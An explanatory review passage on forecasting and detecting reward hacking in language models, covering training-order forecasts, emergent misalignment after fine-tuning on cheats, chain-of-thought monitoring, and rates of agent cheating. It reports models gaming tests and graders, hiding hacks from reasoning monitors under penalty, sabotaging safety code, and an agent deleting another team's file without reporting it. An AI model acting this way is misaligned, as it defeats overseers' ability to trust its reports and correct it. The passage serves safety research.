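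SimHack is a more recent attempt to predict the timing. For each programming problem, it tracks the probability that the language model's answer will be correct, a hack or something else, without modeling the language model's billions of parameters. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of answers and adjusts the probabilities, including those for other problems. It estimates the size of these adjustments from a few real training runs.

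Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the median step at which hacking would take over in eight training plans for the larger model. Its forecasts missed the actual median step by 11.3 percent on average. Running the real training five times and using those runs as the forecast gave an error of 23.5 percent. SimHack was more accurate because the timing varies a lot by chance, and SimHack can simulate each plan a hundred times.

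The order of the problems strongly affected when hacking began. Training on easy problems first, a common practice, made hacking start earlier than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard problems are left until the end, when few correct answers are available to compete with the hacks. Sampling more answers per problem also made hacking start earlier, because the model was more likely to find the trick. They used SimHack to pick four orders that, in real training, delayed hacking by an average of 96.6 percent compared with four ordinary orders.

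This is the best evidence so far that developers can forecast how common gaming will become before they train a model. But Deng and colleagues planted both loopholes, knew how to detect them, and drew all the problems from the same collection. The forecast also depended on the small model finding the tricks in the runs that SimHack learned from. If only the large model could find a trick, as in Pan's traffic task, those runs would not include it.

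### Effects beyond the gamed task

Gaming one task can also change how a model behaves on others, and until 2025 few researchers expected the change to reach so far. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as recommending that AI enslave humans, while the original model almost never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security.

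Before publishing, Betley and colleagues also showed researchers a list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results very surprising. This survey is better evidence than people's memories of what they expected, because the researchers didn't yet know which results were real. It measured surprise rather than probability, but it suggests that most of them would have failed to predict even the kind of behaviour, let alone its rate.

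In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect from reward hacking. They first trained a model on invented documents that described ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning on some of Anthropic's real coding environments. Misalignment rose on all six evaluations at about the time the model began to cheat successfully in more than 2 percent of attempts. It didn't rise in a comparison run where they penalised cheating on the same tasks. When they asked the cheating model to work on a safety research project's code, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time.

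This timing gives developers a good reason to test for other kinds of misbehaviour as soon as successful cheating rises slightly, before the cheating becomes common. The study is weaker evidence of how often this will happen in ordinary training, because the invented documents made it easier for the model to discover the cheats.

How the model interpreted cheating also seems to matter. When MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 percent. This fits Betley's result with the computer security class. A developer who knew only how often each model cheated could not have predicted the difference in misalignment.

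Training a model on minor cheats may also lead it to more serious ones. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that fine-tuning on cheats that did minor harm raised the rate of successful cheating from 28 to 78 percent on tasks where cheating did serious harm. Fine-tuning only on tasks without oversight raised the rate of cheating from 23 to 50 percent on tasks where the model had to evade oversight to cheat. The tasks were all artificial and had a similar structure, so some of the increase may come from the model learning the format.

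Researchers can now predict this kind of side effect, because they have seen it several times. They still can't reliably predict its size.

### Written reasoning as an early warning

During training, developers can read what a model writes while it works. If the model describes a trick before using it, they can learn exactly how it works from a single attempt. This is detection more than forecasting, but it can still happen before the trick becomes common.

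In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had one language model read another's reasoning on programming tasks. This caught reward hacking, such as ending the program early so that the tests never ran, far better than looking only at the model's actions and final answers. GPT-4o could effectively monitor o3-mini, a stronger model.

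Developers can penalise a model during training whenever its reasoning reveals a trick. Baker and colleagues found that a little of this training helped, but too much taught the model to hide its intentions while it continued to cheat. The penalty depends on what the model writes, so a model can avoid it by giving up the trick or by not mentioning it.

Google later measured the size of this effect in a small training run that wasn't part of any released model, where a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose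 from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If the run had begun with 100 hacks and their number had grown as fast as those features did, it would have ended with about 126. The model would have mentioned about 89 hacks in its reasoning at the start and 80 at the end, while the unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46. Hacking would have increased by about a quarter, but a developer who counted only the mentioned hacks would have seen a decline of about 10 percent, and one who counted suspicious words would have seen a larger decline.

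In a comparable run where the penalty didn't depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking about as often as before, so the penalty is the most likely cause. But even at the start, the model failed to mention about one hack in nine, so reasoning that didn't mention hacking never ruled it out.

Developers can also make this mistake without noticing. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8 percent of the reasoning to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This doesn't establish that any of these models learned to hide its reasoning, but it makes it less reassuring when their reasoning shows no sign of an unintended strategy. Written reasoning is most useful as a warning when developers have kept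 it hidden from the reward function and check the finished work too.

### Rates differ between models and settings

Even when we know what kind of cheating to expect, how often it will happen is very uncertain. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8 percent. Google released Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen within a week of each other in November, but Neon scored 8.0 percent and Hydrogen 18.6 percent. An older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 62.8 percent, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

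The agents cheated in familiar ways, such as tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A developer could easily have predicted that some agents would delete files they shouldn't. But the highest rate in the tracker is almost 80 times the lowest, so the developer couldn't have known from that prediction how worried to be about a particular model.

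An average also hides differences between tasks. A model that cheats in 20 percent of runs might cheat in every run of five scenarios and never in the other twenty, or it might cheat in a fifth of the runs of each scenario. To estimate the rate for a new task, developers would need to know which pattern is closer to the truth.

The rate of cheating can also change with what an agent has just seen. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which more than 20,000 agents, based on six leading models, could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33 percent cheated. After seeing a cheat that had been accepted, 94 percent did. Most agents also copied cheats that were labelled as rejected.

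The effect persisted when agents moved to a different problem with an empty record. On that problem, 70 percent cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent if their earlier record had been empty. Testing single agents would therefore badly underestimate the rate of cheating in a team where one agent had already cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

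Published rates of cheating differ partly because some studies look for it more thoroughly than others. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks from the Cybench benchmark and found cheating in 37.1 percent of successful attempts. An earlier NIST audit had found it in 0.3 percent of its logs, and another study had found it in 3.4 percent of successful attempts. The NIST figure isn't directly comparable because it includes failed attempts, and the models and settings also differed. But a developer who had relied on either earlier figure would have expected far too little cheating. The UK's AISI treats its own rates as lower bounds because the model it uses to look for cheating may miss some cases.

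Warnings in the prompt reduced cheating overall, but not always predictably. When Kouremetis listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, the overall rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Four of the models, though, cheated more when given a warning. The models also changed how they cheated, searching the web less for published solutions and probing the test's own infrastructure more. A forecast based on how they cheated without warnings would have missed this shift.

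Developers can sometimes block an unintended strategy without predicting exactly what it will be. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer that tested a model's changes to software in a separate environment, so that nothing the model had done to its own environment could directly affect the tests. This blocks many strategies at once, including ones nobody has thought of. The developer also deleted later versions of the software, which might have revealed the right answer, and used another model to look for hacks among the solutions that passed.

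The same developer checked whether nearly identical solutions received different grades. This check can reveal a faulty grader even if the model never mentions a trick and nobody knows what the trick is. It works only after the model has submitted several similar solutions, so it can give a warning during training but not before.
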